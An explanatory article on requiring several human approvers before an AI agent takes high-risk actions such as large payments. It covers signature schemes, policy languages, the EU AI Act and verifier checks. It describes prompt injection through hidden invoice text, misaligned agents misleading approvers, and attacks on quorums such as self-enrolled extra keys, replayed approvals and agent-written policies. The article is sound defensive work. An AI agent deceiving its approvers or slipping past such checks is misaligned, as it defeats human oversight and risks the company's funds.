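# Human approval quorums for AI agent actions, and how to count distinct people

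## What is an approval quorum, and why ask for several people?

An approval quorum is a rule that lets an AI agent carry out a sensitive action only after at least k people from a list of n have approved that exact action. The usual shorthand is k-of-n. An AI agent is software that is built on an AI model and takes actions through tools, such as sending money or changing a production system.

A hypothetical company uses an agent to read invoices, match them with orders and prepare payments. The agent proposes to transfer 2.4 million dollars to a supplier's bank account. For a payment of that size, the company requires two of three named officers to approve: the treasurer, the controller and the chief financial officer. The agent is the initiator, the party that proposes the action, so it may not approve the payment. The three officers are the approvers, and the list of their names and roles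 is the roster for this action. Requiring two of three, instead of two of two, lets the company pay its supplier when one officer is unavailable.

### From a signature to a person

The payment software cannot detect who is sitting at the treasurer's desk, so *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) relies on digital signatures, which the software can check. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, a work in progress that Iman Schrock submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It is not an IETF standard, and Schrock writes for EMILIA Protocol, a company that develops the scheme.

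Each officer's device holds a secret key, which has a matching public key that anyone may have. The device uses the secret key to compute a digital signature over some data, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the matching secret key signed exactly that data. In the transfer case, the data include an action hash, a short digest computed from the payee, the account number, the amount and every other detail of the payment. If someone alters one digit of the account number, the hash changes and the treasurer's signature no longer matches. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an earlier individual draft, describes this for one approver. A quorum collects several such signatures over the same hash.

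Many people already have a suitable key, called a passkey. A phone, laptop or hardware token stores it and normally uses it only after someone unlocks the device with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. Schrock's quorum draft relies on WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, and accepts an approval only if the device reports that someone unlocked it this way.

A public key doesn't contain a name, so someone must first register it under an approver identifier such as "treasurer-01", a step called enrolment. The approver directory is the signed record of which keys belong to which identifiers. The verifier, the system that decides whether the approvals satisfy the rule before the money moves, looks up the keys there. It accepts the directory because it accepts the signer's authority without further proof, which makes the signer a trust root. The link between a signature and the actual treasurer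 therefore depends on how carefully someone else made the record, perhaps years earlier.

Some approval systems use no personal signatures. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business for customers who build agents, describes a workflow that pauses and sends a token to an approval application. The reviewer decides in the application, which holds the credentials and returns the token on the reviewer's behalf. The workflow therefore relies on the application to identify who decided. Software in this arrangement counts account names, while Schrock's verifier counts keys, and neither counts people directly.

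### What the second approver is for

Several things can go wrong with the 2.4 million dollar transfer, and a second approver helps with each for a different reason. It helps to consider them separately, because a measure that deals with one may do nothing about another. For example, a hardware token protects the treasurer's key from thieves but does not stop a dishonest treasurer from misusing it.

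The fault may lie with the agent. An invoice can contain hidden text that instructs the agent to replace the supplier's account number, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the agent may be misaligned, pursuing aims its operators did not intend. One honest, attentive approver is enough to stop an agent acting alone, as long as the agent cannot access any approver's key. A second approver matters when the first has believed the agent's misleading account of the payment. The agent must also be unable to influence whether the quorum applies. AWS advises customers to classify an action's risk with fixed rules rather than a language model that has read the same untrusted content, since hostile text could lead the model to mark a dangerous payment as low-risk.

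A company needs other defences against a stolen key, because signatures made with it are valid. A thief with one key can take the money if one approval is enough, but needs another key if the company requires two. How much harder that is depends on where the keys are kept. If two officers keep their keys on separate phones, the thief has to compromise both. If both keys sync to accounts that the same help desk can reset, one persuasive phone call might get the thief both keys.

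Now suppose that the keys are safe but the treasurer is a thief. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* gives the classic reason for involving someone else, which is that anyone attempting fraud must then collude with at least one other user. Coercion becomes harder too, since a criminal who threatens the treasurer's family must also pressure the controller or the chief financial officer. Both protections depend on the other user being a different person. A treasurer who has enrolled a second key of their own under the controller's identifier can commit the fraud without recruiting anyone. Computer scientists use the term Sybil attack for any case where one party gains weight by presenting several identities.

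Carelessness is probably the most common of these threats. An honest officer with a well-guarded key approves the transfer without noticing that the account number is new. Missouri's statement notes that a second operator will often catch mistakes that the first made or missed, and it lists this benefit separately from fraud prevention. Proof that the approvers are two different people helps less against carelessness than against fraud, because both can approve without reading. AWS warns that sending every agent action to a human produces rubber-stamp approvals, and Schrock wants quorums only for rare actions with serious consequences.

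Schrock claims only that with a quorum, one compromised agent, one stolen key or one malicious or coerced approver is no longer enough to cause the action. Schrock acknowledges that a quorum does not defeat collusion among the required number of people, coercion of all of them at once, or one person who controls several enrolled identities, and the draft forbids implementers to advertise a quorum as collusion-proof. The last limit deserves the most attention because collusion and mass coercion still require an attacker to deal with several people, while one person with enough identities can approve the action alone, which is the single point of failure the company set out to remove.

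### Older rules of the same kind

Requiring more than one person for a sensitive action predates AI. Schrock takes the model from the two-person rule for releasing nuclear weapons, and describes it as meaning that no single human, however senior, can cause the action alone. This slightly overstates the nuclear case, since a US president can order a launch without anyone's consent; the two-person rule binds those who handle the weapons and carry out the order. Banks use a similar practice called dual control, in which one employee enters a large payment and another releases it, or two employees each know half of the combination to a vault.

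The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) formalises the practice for computer systems in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from which organisations select protections. Under the entry on dual authorization, AC-3(2), an organisation lists privileged commands or other actions that two authorised individuals must approve before the system runs them. NIST intends this to reduce the risk from insiders. It suggests rotating the duty to make collusion less likely, presumably because two people who always sign together have time to plan it. It also asks organisations to consider emergencies, in which waiting for a second person could endanger the public or the environment.

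NIST published this fifth revision of the catalogue in September 2020 and wrote it for computer systems in general. Its terms still fit an agent well enough, because the parent control, AC-3, governs access by users and by processes that act on their behalf, and an agent is such a process. The agent can request the transfer, but AC-3(2) reserves approval for individuals.

Dual authorization, AC-3(2), is optional. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems* lists the starting controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and does not include it at any level. A related control, AC-5 on separation of duties, is in the moderate and high baselines, as STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties* records. Dual authorization requires two people for one decision, whereas separation of duties gives different jobs to different people, so that abuse of any one job requires an accomplice. For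 example, the discussion of AC-5 reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* says that staff who administer access control should not also administer audit. It adds that violations can span several systems, so organisations need to look at all of them together.

A quorum needs controls on both payment approval and approver enrollment. If a company's treasurer approves payments and also administers the approver directory, they can satisfy a two-of-three rule alone by enrolling extra keys that they control. An auditor who examined only the payment system would miss this problem.

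### Two natural persons in the EU AI Act

EU law already requires at least two people to confirm some results from one kind of AI system. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended to 27 July 2026) applies to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. They may not act or make a decision based on certain biometric identifications unless at least two natural persons (humans, not companies) have separately verified and confirmed the identification. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

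The requirement covers only remote biometric identification systems, which are listed in point 1(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines them as systems intended to identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. One of the Commission's examples is a stadium camera system whose images are matched against a database after an incident to find the offenders. The requirement does not cover unlocking a smartphone or logging in to a bank account. The article therefore does not apply to the company's transfer, even if all three officers unlock their passkeys with their faces.

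Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from the two-person check only where Union or national law treats the check as disproportionate.

The check exists because an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned, according to the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The same passage allows the two people to come from one organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. An agent quorum on those terms might accept an approval from the employee who told the agent to prepare the payment. The company has to decide whether that employee counts as part of the initiator, and a rule that bars only the agent from approving doesn't settle the question.

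Article 14(5) does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies the high-risk rules for Annex III systems, including Article 14, from 2 December 2027. For systems on the market or in service before that date, the rules generally bind operators only if the design changes significantly from then on. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

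### Three questions about one transfer

No comparable law requires the invented company to have two people approve its agent's payments. The pressure to require this comes from what agents can now do. In drafts from 2026, Schrock observes that agents are acquiring credentials that permit irreversible operations, and presents the quorum as a way to give an agent real authority without creating a single point of failure. AWS lists financial transactions among the operations that need stricter approval than a routine change, but leaves customers to decide whether that means several reviewers.

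Suppose the verifier has received two valid signatures for the $2.4 million transfer. Did the key holders approve this exact action? How many people hold those keys? Did they judge independently?

Cryptography can largely show whether the approvals belong to this payment, because each signature covers the action hash. It is harder to tell how many people approved. In another individual draft, on binding human authorisations to actions, Schrock asks for distinct accountable humans and "not merely distinct signatures", but two signatures from one person with two enrolled keys look just like signatures from two people. Signatures also don't show whether each person made an independent judgement. The controller may have checked the account number against the contract, or may have seen the treasurer's name on the screen and tapped "approve", and the signature would be equally valid in both cases.

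## How is a quorum requirement written down?

Someone at the company has to turn "two of the three officers" into a rule that software can evaluate. The most general way is to list the groups of approvers whose joint approval is enough.

### Sufficient groups

Any two of the treasurer, the controller and the chief financial officer are enough to approve the 2.4 million dollar transfer. All three are enough too, because an extra approval does no harm. Cryptographers call a family of sufficient groups an access structure. A k-of-n rule is an access structure that consists of every group of at least k people from the roster of n.

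Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, a preprint about systems of several AI agents, call such a family an authorization hypergraph. An edge in an ordinary graph joins two points, while an edge in a hypergraph can join any number of them, so one edge can represent one sufficient group. Take Q(x) as the list of sufficient groups for an action x, and S as the set of people who signed. The signers can authorise x if

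Q ⊆ S for at least one group Q in Q(x),

which means that the signers include everyone in at least one listed group. Only the smallest groups need to be on the list. A 2-of-3 rule has three of them, 3-of-5 has ten and 5-of-7 has twenty-one, so people usually write the two numbers instead.

Zhu and colleagues keep this list separate from the record of which agents can message which others and the record of which agents can ask a tool to act. An agent can therefore forward the treasurer's approval to the payment system without being allowed to approve anything itself.

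The authority cut is the size of the smallest group of signers whose approval is sufficient. An attacker has to compromise at least that many signers to obtain valid approval of a false claim, which means one if a single signature is enough and two under a 2-of-3 rule. This holds only if each signer controls their own credential and shares it with nobody.

The authority cut also doesn't specify which groups are sufficient. If the company removed the chief financial officer from the roster and required both the treasurer and the controller to approve, the cut would still be two. A thief would have only one pair of keys to target instead of three, but the company couldn't pay anyone while either officer was on holiday.

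Zhu and colleagues also tested such rules on AI models, using simulated signers and invented tasks. Under a 2-of-3 rule, Claude Sonnet 5 took the permitted action on only 0.8% of true claims. In a separate test, Llama 4 Maverick acted on every true claim, whether the rule required one signer, two particular signers or any two of three. It also acted on every false claim once the attacker controlled enough signers to satisfy the rule. Llama was the only model to pass the screening for that test, and the screening partly selected for the expected behaviour, so the results don't show whether agents in general work better with one form of rule than another.

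### Rules that k-of-n cannot express

A k-of-n rule treats everyone on the roster alike, so if one pair is enough, every pair is. Suppose the company wants one finance officer and one security officer to approve any change to a supplier's bank details. Ana and Ben work in finance, and Carla and Dev work in security. The rule must accept Ana and Carla but reject Ana and Ben, and no value of k does this because both groups have two members.

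Giving some people more votes than others doesn't help either. Suppose the approvers' votes must add up to at least t. Ana and Carla together must reach t, and so must Ben and Dev, so the four of them hold at least 2t votes. But Ana and Ben together must fall short of t, and so must Carla and Dev, so the four hold less than 2t, which is a contradiction.

A rule that requires two approvers from different departments has the same problem. With three departments of two people each, there are fifteen possible pairs. In three of those pairs, both people are from the same department, so the other twelve satisfy the rule.

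A rule that requires approvals from two departments can also count one person twice. If Ana works in both finance and security and her name is on both lists, software that looks for "an approval from finance" and "an approval from security" may accept her one signature for both. The rule needs a separate condition that the two approvals come from different approvers.

### Older policy languages

Engineers could write rules like these long before AI agents existed. Blaze (1999), in *The KeyNote Trust-Management System Version 2*, describes a language for stating which keys may authorise which actions. One field of a KeyNote rule lists the keys, with `&&` for "and", `||` for "or" and `2-of(...)` for a threshold. With names standing in for keys, the company's rule for bank details would be

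`(Ana || Ben) && (Carla || Dev)`

If two of three departments must approve an action, a local policy can define a label for each department, state whose keys may act under that label, and then require `2-of` the three labels.

One of Blaze's examples is a spending policy. A company gives its chief financial officer's key authority over spending below 10,000 dollars. The chief financial officer then delegates spending below 7,500 dollars to any two signers from a list of the vice president and five middle managers, provided one of the two is the vice president. Only five of the fifteen possible pairs meet that condition. From 2,500 dollars upwards, the software approves the request and logs it.

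The chief financial officer's key keeps the authority that it delegates, so spending below 7,500 dollars does not always need two people. For a 5,000 dollar expense, the sufficient groups are the five pairs and the chief financial officer alone, so the authority cut is one. Finding out how many signers an action needs means collecting every rule that could authorise it, not only the one that mentions two people.

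Blaze mentions "two person control" as a use for requests with several signers, but KeyNote counts keys rather than people. Another example gives a user called J. Feigenbaum three keys, one for each of three cryptographic algorithms, and joins them with "or". This is harmless because any one of them is enough. If someone put the same three keys into a `2-of` list, Feigenbaum could satisfy the rule alone. A single key might even be enough, because KeyNote evaluates a threshold of K by taking the K-th highest answer in the list and counting repeated answers separately. Read literally, this means that if a list names the treasurer's key twice, that key alone would satisfy `2-of`.

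Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI) dates from the same period. A draft of *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1998) defines a principal as a signature key and calls the person or other entity that controls it a keyholder. The published version (Ellison, 1999) specifies a threshold by two numbers, K and N, and a list of N keys or names. K of them must each pass the permission to the same recipient through signed certificates. The recipient gets only what all K grants have in common. If the treasurer's grant runs from Monday to Wednesday and the controller's from Tuesday to Friday, the recipient may act only on Tuesday and Wednesday.

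Ellison wanted thresholds mainly to make important keys last longer, since an organisation can replace one lost or stolen key while the others still work. In the main example, any three of seven keys can grant ordinary permissions, but changing the list of keys takes five. The invented company could similarly require two officers for a payment but all three for a change to the roster, which would stop a treasurer from adding approvers alone. The stricter rule in Ellison's example tolerates only two lost keys instead of four. Once three are lost, the remaining keyholders can still grant permissions but can no longer replace the missing keys.

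SPKI counts keys too, and Ellison expected that one person might hold several in order to frustrate attempts to build dossiers.

A few years later, Li, Mitchell and Winsborough published the RT framework, a family of languages built around roles such as "finance officer". An ordinary role is a set of principals. RT also has manifold roles, which can express thresholds and separation of duty. A manifold role is a set of groups, and the members of any one group can act together, so it is the same thing as an access structure. RT can also require that the approvals come from disjoint sets of principals, which solves the problem of Ana's two departments.

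A later extension of RT added identity roles to enforce separation of duty when one person holds several keys. This brings RT closer than the other languages to counting people, but someone still has to record which keys belong to which person.

### A policy for agent actions

Schrock's individual draft on quorums, in revision 04 of September 2026, is less expressive than KeyNote about who may combine with whom, but it adds order and timing. The company's payment rule would look like this:

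```
{
  "mode": "threshold",
  "required": 2,
  "approvers": [
    {"role": "treasurer",  "approver": "ep:approver:treasurer-01"},
    {"role": "controller", "approver": "ep:approver:controller-01"},
    {"role": "cfo",        "approver": "ep:approver:cfo-01"}
  ],
  "distinct_humans": true,
  "window_sec": 900
}
```

In threshold mode, any two eligible approvers are enough, in any order. The `required` field is k, and it must not exceed the number of distinct approvers available from the roster.

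The `approvers` field lists who can approve the action. Each entry pairs a role with one approver identifier. The verifier accepts a signature only if the signer's exact pair is listed, so a valid signature from an enrolled employee who isn't listed doesn't count. When a new controller takes over under a new identifier, someone has to revise the policy. Each approver also signs a hash of the policy, so signatures made under the old version don't count under the new one.

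In threshold mode, the roles can't express the finance-and-security rule. The verifier checks each signer's role and identifier against the roster and then counts signers across all roles. If Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev are all on the roster and `required` is 2, Ana and Ben can approve the change between them. The company could write one policy for each department, with one approver required in each, and have its own software require both. That software would also have to check that the same person hadn't satisfied both policies.

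If `distinct_humans` is true, which is the default, each approver identifier may fill only one slot. Despite its name, the field compares identifiers, not people. No key may count twice under either setting, but if the field is false, one identifier with two enrolled keys can count as two approvals.

The `window_sec` field sets the longest time allowed between the first signature and any later one. With a 15-minute window, if the treasurer signs at 9:00, a second officer has until 9:15. Schrock includes the limit because a half-finished quorum helps an attacker, who has fewer approvers left to compromise.

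Changing `mode` to `"ordered"` restricts the access structure as well as the order of signatures. The first signature must come from the first person on the roster, the second from the second person, and so on. With `required` still at 2, the treasurer and the controller can approve the payment in that order, and the chief financial officer may add a third approval. The treasurer and the chief financial officer cannot approve it on their own, because the second signature must be the controller's.

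Only one pair of officers can thus satisfy an ordered 2-of-3 rule, the first two on the list, while any of three pairs can satisfy the ordinary rule. If either of those first two officers is away, the company can't pay its supplier. This difference doesn't arise in Schrock's own example, which requires all three people on its roster: a program officer, an authorizing official and an inspector general.

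Order is useful when later approvers should know what earlier ones decided, and Schrock recommends showing them those decisions in high-value cases. Two further optional fields, `ordered_chain` and `ordered_chain_profile`, require each later approver's signature to cover the previous completed approval. Without these fields, the order depends on the times recorded in the approvals, which Schrock does not treat as proof of when anyone signed.

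### Refusal, silence and the author of the rule

A list of sufficient groups cannot express a veto, because adding a person to a sufficient group never makes it insufficient. Any rule about refusals has to be written separately.

Under *counter-sign* (Kumaresan, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from Countersign Labs, a single rejection immediately ends any request with a quorum greater than one, however many approvals have already arrived. If the company added this veto to its 2-of-3 rule, one officer could stop a payment by refusing it, but one officer's absence still would not stop it. Without the veto, two of the three officers would have to withhold approval to stop the payment.

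The veto helps a careful officer prevent a bad payment, but it also lets a thief with one stolen key block every payment the company tries to make, even though that key alone can't approve one. The draft doesn't specify how long the payment system should wait for a possible refusal. If the treasurer and the controller approve within a minute, the chief financial officer may not have opened the request yet.

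Schrock handles refusals less strictly. An approver can sign a denial, and a denied authorization can never later become an approval. But for the quorum as a whole, Schrock describes the denial as adverse evidence that the company can weigh. The conditions for a satisfied quorum contain no veto, so a company that wants one has to add it.

In Kumaresan's draft, every request also has a timeout and a default outcome, which applies if nobody settles the request in time. For a quorum greater than one, the default may not be approval, and the quorum may not include a "vouched" approver, meaning someone whose decision the coordinating service attests instead of the person signing with their own key. Neither restriction applies to a single approver, so the draft allows a request to go through because nobody answered it.

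In this scheme the agent itself sends the rule with the request. It signs an object called an Intent, which contains the proposed action, the permitted approvers and their keys, the quorum, the timeout and the default. In one of Kumaresan's examples, an agent asks to publish a post on the company's page. The Intent names the chief marketing officer and the brand lead as approvers and sets the quorum to two, the timeout to 900 seconds and the default to rejection.

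Kumaresan is mainly concerned with a dishonest coordinating service, and including the approvers' keys in the signed Intent prevents that service from quietly substituting others. It doesn't protect against a compromised agent, which could write an Intent with a quorum of one or name only the officer most likely to approve without reading. Kumaresan leaves policy decisions outside the protocol, and the draft's steps for resolving a request don't include comparing the Intent with a rule that the company holds elsewhere. Schrock requires the payment system to obtain the full policy from its own authenticated source and reject any set of approvals that arrives with a different policy. A company using counter-sign would need the same safeguard to prevent its agent from choosing how many people must approve its actions.

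*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), a preprint from the company Helixar, describes a protocol that doesn't specify how many approvals are required. When two people approve jointly, the first issues a signed token, and the second issues another that refers to it. The tokens show who approved and in what order, but the application has to check whether two approvals were enough. Dalugoda plans to add M-of-N approval, another name for k-of-n, in the next version.

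### When agents hold some of the keys

Schrock excludes the initiator from the quorum, so if an agent initiates an action that requires two approvals, both must come from someone other than the agent. Other systems list the agent as a signer, and then k, the required number of approvals, no longer equals the number of human approvals.

Suppose that a of the keys on the roster belong to agents, and that all of those agents sign. People then have to supply the other k − a approvals. If the company wants at least h human approvals every time, it needs k − a ≥ h, or

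k ≥ a + h.

With one agent on the roster and two human approvals required, k must be at least three.

Safe provides blockchain accounts that release funds only after enough of their registered signers approve. Its guidance *Human approval for AI agent actions*, which was online in December 2025, recommends a 2-of-3, 3-of-5 or 5-of-7 rule for an account that an agent uses, with the agent as one signer. It advises a threshold of at least two, so that at least one person has to approve, and more signers than the threshold, so that the account still works if someone loses a key.

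The advice satisfies the inequality for a = 1 and h = 1. It stops working under the smaller thresholds if the company later adds more agents to the same roster. This table gives the fewest human approvals that each rule guarantees:

| Rule | One agent key | Two agent keys | Three agent keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5-of-7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A company with a 2-of-3 account might replace one of the two people with a second agent, perhaps to check the first agent's work. The account would still require two signatures, but the agents could now supply both.

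Even with one agent, a 2-of-3 account requires only one person's approval, because the agent supplies the other signature when it proposes a transaction. Safe claims that nobody can compromise the account by persuading the agent to execute a malicious transaction. The agent can't execute one alone, but an attacker who has deceived it already has one of the two signatures and needs only one person to approve without checking. To guarantee two human approvals, the company would need a threshold of at least three, such as 3-of-5.

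The value of a should include every key that an agent can use, regardless of whose name is on it. If the controller keeps a signing key in a file on a laptop, and an agent on that laptop can read the file, that key counts too. If the company leaves such keys out, it will overestimate how many people its rule requires.

On a mixed roster, the number of people needed to meet the threshold also depends on whether the agent signs. A 5-of-7 account with one agent needs four people if the agent signs and five if it is offline or declines. A company that wants two people to approve can leave the agent off the roster and set k to two. The agent can still sign its proposal, as it does in counter-sign, but that signature doesn't count towards the quorum.

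Safe also warns that collecting approvals can take minutes or hours, so a company that moved the same approvers to Schrock's scheme would probably have to lengthen the default 15-minute window.

The same "2" can therefore mean different things in different systems, depending on what the software counts and whether the party asking for the action can be part of the count:

| Scheme | What it counts | Can the requester count towards k? |
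|---|---|---|
| Ellison's SPKI | Keys, or names that lead to keys | The definition of a threshold doesn't prevent it |
| Blaze's KeyNote | Keys or labels | Yes, since KeyNote treats everyone who authorises an action as a requester |
| Schrock's quorum policy | Approver identifiers, each with a different key | No, under the default setting |
| Kumaresan's counter-sign | Enrolled approvers, each with their own key | No, since the agent can only propose |
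| Safe's account for agents | Signer addresses on a blockchain | Yes, since the agent is one of the signers |

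## How does a verifier check a set of approvals?

Suppose the company adopts Schrock's 2-of-3 policy and the agent proposes the $2.4 million transfer. A service called the orchestrator sends the proposal to the three officers and collects their signatures. The payment system is the verifier, and it has to reach the right decision even if the agent or the orchestrator is dishonest.

Revision 12 of Schrock's receipts draft (August 2026) describes most of the procedure. The quorum draft adds the rules for a group of approvers.

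### From the proposal to the signatures

The transfer starts as an action object, a structured text that gives the type of action, the payee's account, the amount, the initiator and a few other details. Two programs can write the same details differently. For example, these two lines mean the same thing:

```
{"currency": "USD", "amount": "2400000.00"}
{"amount":"2400000.00","currency":"USD"}
```

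A hash function computes unrelated digests from them because their characters differ. Schrock therefore uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published set of rules that gives every object a single written form, in this case the second line. Without it, the treasurer's genuine signature would fail verification whenever the payment system arranged the fields differently from the treasurer's phone.

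Text is dangerous if two programs can read it differently. If the name "amount" appeared twice, the phone might display the first value while the payment system paid the second. Implementations must reject repeated names, malformed characters, very deep nesting and numbers that some programs would round.

The action hash is the SHA-256 digest of the canonical text. SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest. If the treasurer signed only the words "payment approved", without the action hash, a compromised agent could attach the signature to any payment.

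The officers don't sign the action hash by itself. The orchestrator builds a separate authorization context for each of them, which contains the action hash and the conditions of the approval, and the officer's device signs a hash of the whole context. Each field prevents a different misuse:

| Field in the signed context | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Action hash | An approval of one payment could release another |
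| Policy hash | An approval given under a strict policy could count under a weaker one |
| Audience, the system that may accept the approval | An approval meant for a test system could work on the real one |
| Approver identifier and position | The verifier couldn't tell whose place on the roster the signature fills |
| Nonce, a random number used for one approver's context | Someone could pass off an old signature as a new one |
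| Issue and expiry times | An approval could stay usable for months |
| Authorization instance, a random number for the whole attempt | Someone could combine approvals from different attempts |

Each officer then signs separately, so the payment system doesn't have to rely on the orchestrator to report who approved. Implementers could instead split one secret key into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it, but Schrock forbids them to describe this as a human quorum. Rebuilding the key proves only that someone combined enough shares, not that two people reviewed the payment.

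### Approvals from different attempts

The last field in the table addresses a problem that arises only when an action needs more than one approver. Suppose the treasurer signs at 10:00, then hears that the supplier's account details may be false, and the company abandons the attempt. At 10:05 someone resubmits the same action object, and the controller, who hasn't heard the warning, signs it. Neither attempt has two approvals, but both signatures are valid, unexpired and cover the same action, so an attacker could present them together as a quorum.

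The authorization instance prevents approvals from different attempts from being combined. The payment system, or another component that it trusts, issues a fresh random number of at least 128 bits for each attempt and records it. Every context in that attempt must contain the same number. The treasurer signed a context containing the first attempt's number and the controller signed one containing the second's, so their approvals cannot count together.

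Schrock does not let the orchestrator choose this number, because a dishonest orchestrator could use the same number in both attempts. The payment system must also compare the signed number with its own record, because checking only that the two contexts match would let it accept a number the orchestrator chose.

### The full check

The payment system receives a bundle that contains the action object, the contexts for all three officers, and two or three signatures. The unsigned context, if there is one, shows who else could have approved. Combining the two drafts, and leaving aside optional features, the payment system has to do the following:

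1. Read the bundle strictly, and reject missing, repeated or unknown parts. Otherwise it might read the bundle differently from the officers' devices.
2. Recompute the action hash from the action object. Otherwise someone could attach the hash of a small payment to a large one.
3. Recompute the hash of every context, and confirm that the contexts agree on the action, policy, audience and authorization instance. The audience must be this payment system, and the instance must be the one on record. Otherwise approvals meant for another system or attempt could count.
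4. Verify each signature with the key that the approver directory lists for that officer, and confirm that the device reported an unlock. Otherwise anyone could sign with a key of their own.
5. Compare the approvers in the contexts with the roster that the company's policy selects for this payment. Otherwise two enrolled employees from another department could approve it.
6. Exclude the initiator, reject a repeated approver identifier or key, and confirm that at least two approvals remain. Otherwise one approval could pass for two.
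7. Check the expiry times against the payment system's own clock, and confirm that the issue times are at most 15 minutes apart. Otherwise a thief could complete an old, half-finished quorum.
8. Look up the policy now in force and compare its hash with the one the officers signed. Otherwise approvals collected before the company tightened its policy would still work.

The 15-minute limit in step 7 is weaker than it looks because it compares the issue times in the contexts, which the orchestrator writes. The payment system relies on its own clock to reject expired approvals.

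One invalid signature fails the whole set. If the treasurer and the controller sign correctly but the third signature is corrupt, the quorum fails even though two officers approved. This can delay a payment, but it can't release one that lacks the required approvals. The orchestrator should reject the corrupt signature when it arrives, using a shorter version of the same check. The payment system must still run the full check itself rather than rely on the orchestrator.

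### Why the payment system needs its own copy of the policy

Schrock describes the quorum check as a function of the policy, the action hash and the approvals. The same inputs always give the same result, so an auditor can repeat the check years later without contacting the company. For the same reason, anyone who can choose the inputs can also determine the result.

Suppose a thief has the treasurer's key and can unlock it. The thief writes a policy with the treasurer as the only approver and `required` set to 1, puts its hash in a context, and signs the context. In the resulting bundle, the signature is valid, the policy hash matches the enclosed policy, and the number of approvals meets the threshold. A payment system that used the enclosed policy would release the money.

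The roster needs the same protection. A presenter could leave `required` at 2 but replace the officers with two accomplices who are real employees with enrolled keys. Schrock therefore requires the verifier to refuse an approver set that the presenter selected, even if every signature is valid.

The payment system must therefore get the roster and the directory, like the policy, from sources it can authenticate without relying on the bundle. The bundle may contain a copy of the policy, but a match with the authenticated policy doesn't validate anything else in the bundle. This is probably the easiest part of the check to get wrong, because software that reads everything from the bundle works correctly whenever the bundle is genuine.

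### Three results instead of two

The receipts draft allows exactly three results. `SATISFIED` means the approvals meet the requirements. `REFUSE` means the verifier found a definite fault, such as a changed account number or a missing approval. `INDETERMINATE` means the verifier could not finish the check, perhaps because the server that lists revoked keys was offline.

The payment is blocked under both `REFUSE` and `INDETERMINATE`, but the company should respond differently to each. A refusal calls for an investigation or new approvals. After an outage, the payment system may be able to check the same approvals again, as long as they haven't expired. With only two results, a programmer would have to treat an outage as either approval or refusal, and treating it as approval would let an attacker use a stolen key by first taking the revocation server offline.

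Schrock treats `SATISFIED` as evidence for a separate decision about whether to pay, so the payment system can still refuse if the account is empty or the supplier is under sanctions. The quorum draft uses a simpler pair of results, satisfied and not satisfied, and treats anything malformed or unrecognised as not satisfied.

### Using the approvals once

The two signatures remain valid after the transfer. If the payment system accepted the same bundle again, the company would pay a total of 4.8 million dollars, although the two approvers authorized only 2.4 million.

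The payment system therefore has to record that it has used this authorization instance. It must check for earlier use and record the new use in one indivisible step. Otherwise two copies of the bundle could arrive together, and both could pass before the system recorded either. Once an attempt is committed, denied or expired, nothing can reopen it.

This protection works only where payment systems share a record of used approvals. If the company runs two payment systems under the same audience name and each keeps its own list of used approvals, each could make the payment once. Schrock does not claim to prevent this. A valid bundle also does not make it safe to retry a payment after a crash, when nobody knows whether the bank received the first instruction.

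How hard the check is to bypass also depends on where it runs. In the strongest arrangement, the system that moves the money does the checking, so only someone who controls that system can bypass the check. A weaker arrangement puts the check in software between the agent and the bank, which still stops a deceived agent but not an administrator who controls the software. In the weakest, the payment goes through regardless of the check, and the approvals serve only as records for an audit.

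### Approval in current agent software

Most agent software has a much simpler approval step. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), an October preprint from the company Sports Vision AI, sets two conditions for an independent approval. Compromising the agent must not be enough to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs. A "yes" typed into a chat that the agent controls fails the first condition, and permission to "continue this session" fails the second. The paper takes the second condition partly from European payment rules, under which an authentication code for a remote payment is valid only for the amount and payee shown to the payer.

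Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, the software libraries that developers use to build and run agents. They ran tests on nine, including OpenAI's Agents SDK, LangGraph and Google's ADK, and read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. In eight runtimes, they could test whether the approved action was the one that ran. Three passed, and Google's ADK resisted changes made through its ordinary interface but not changes by someone who could write to its stored sessions. In the other four, something could alter the action after approval, such as a program allowed to resume the paused agent.

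Five runtimes also failed to enforce single use, because restoring an earlier saved state let the action run twice on one approval. None of the seven runtimes tested for flooding limited how many approval requests an agent could make in one run. By the authors' reading, none of the ten runtimes produces a signed record that an outsider could verify.

A careful developer can fix several of these faults in the default approval features. But a company that only made one of the weaker runtimes pause twice would not have a reliable quorum, because two honest officers could approve the supplier's account number and the agent could then pay a different one.

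### What the approver reads

Even with a perfect signature scheme, an officer's screen may misrepresent the action being signed. A passkey signs the data it receives without displaying them, so the officer relies on other software to show what the data mean. Schrock requires that software to build its display from the action object, never from a separate description, but acknowledges that the signature can't prove it did so. If every officer uses the same faulty software, it can mislead all of them.

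To measure how much the source of the text matters, Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that generates an approval card from the agent's actual request, and compared that card with one containing the agent's own description. They used 609 pairs of user tasks and injected tasks from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. In each, the agent claimed to be doing what the user wanted but requested something else.

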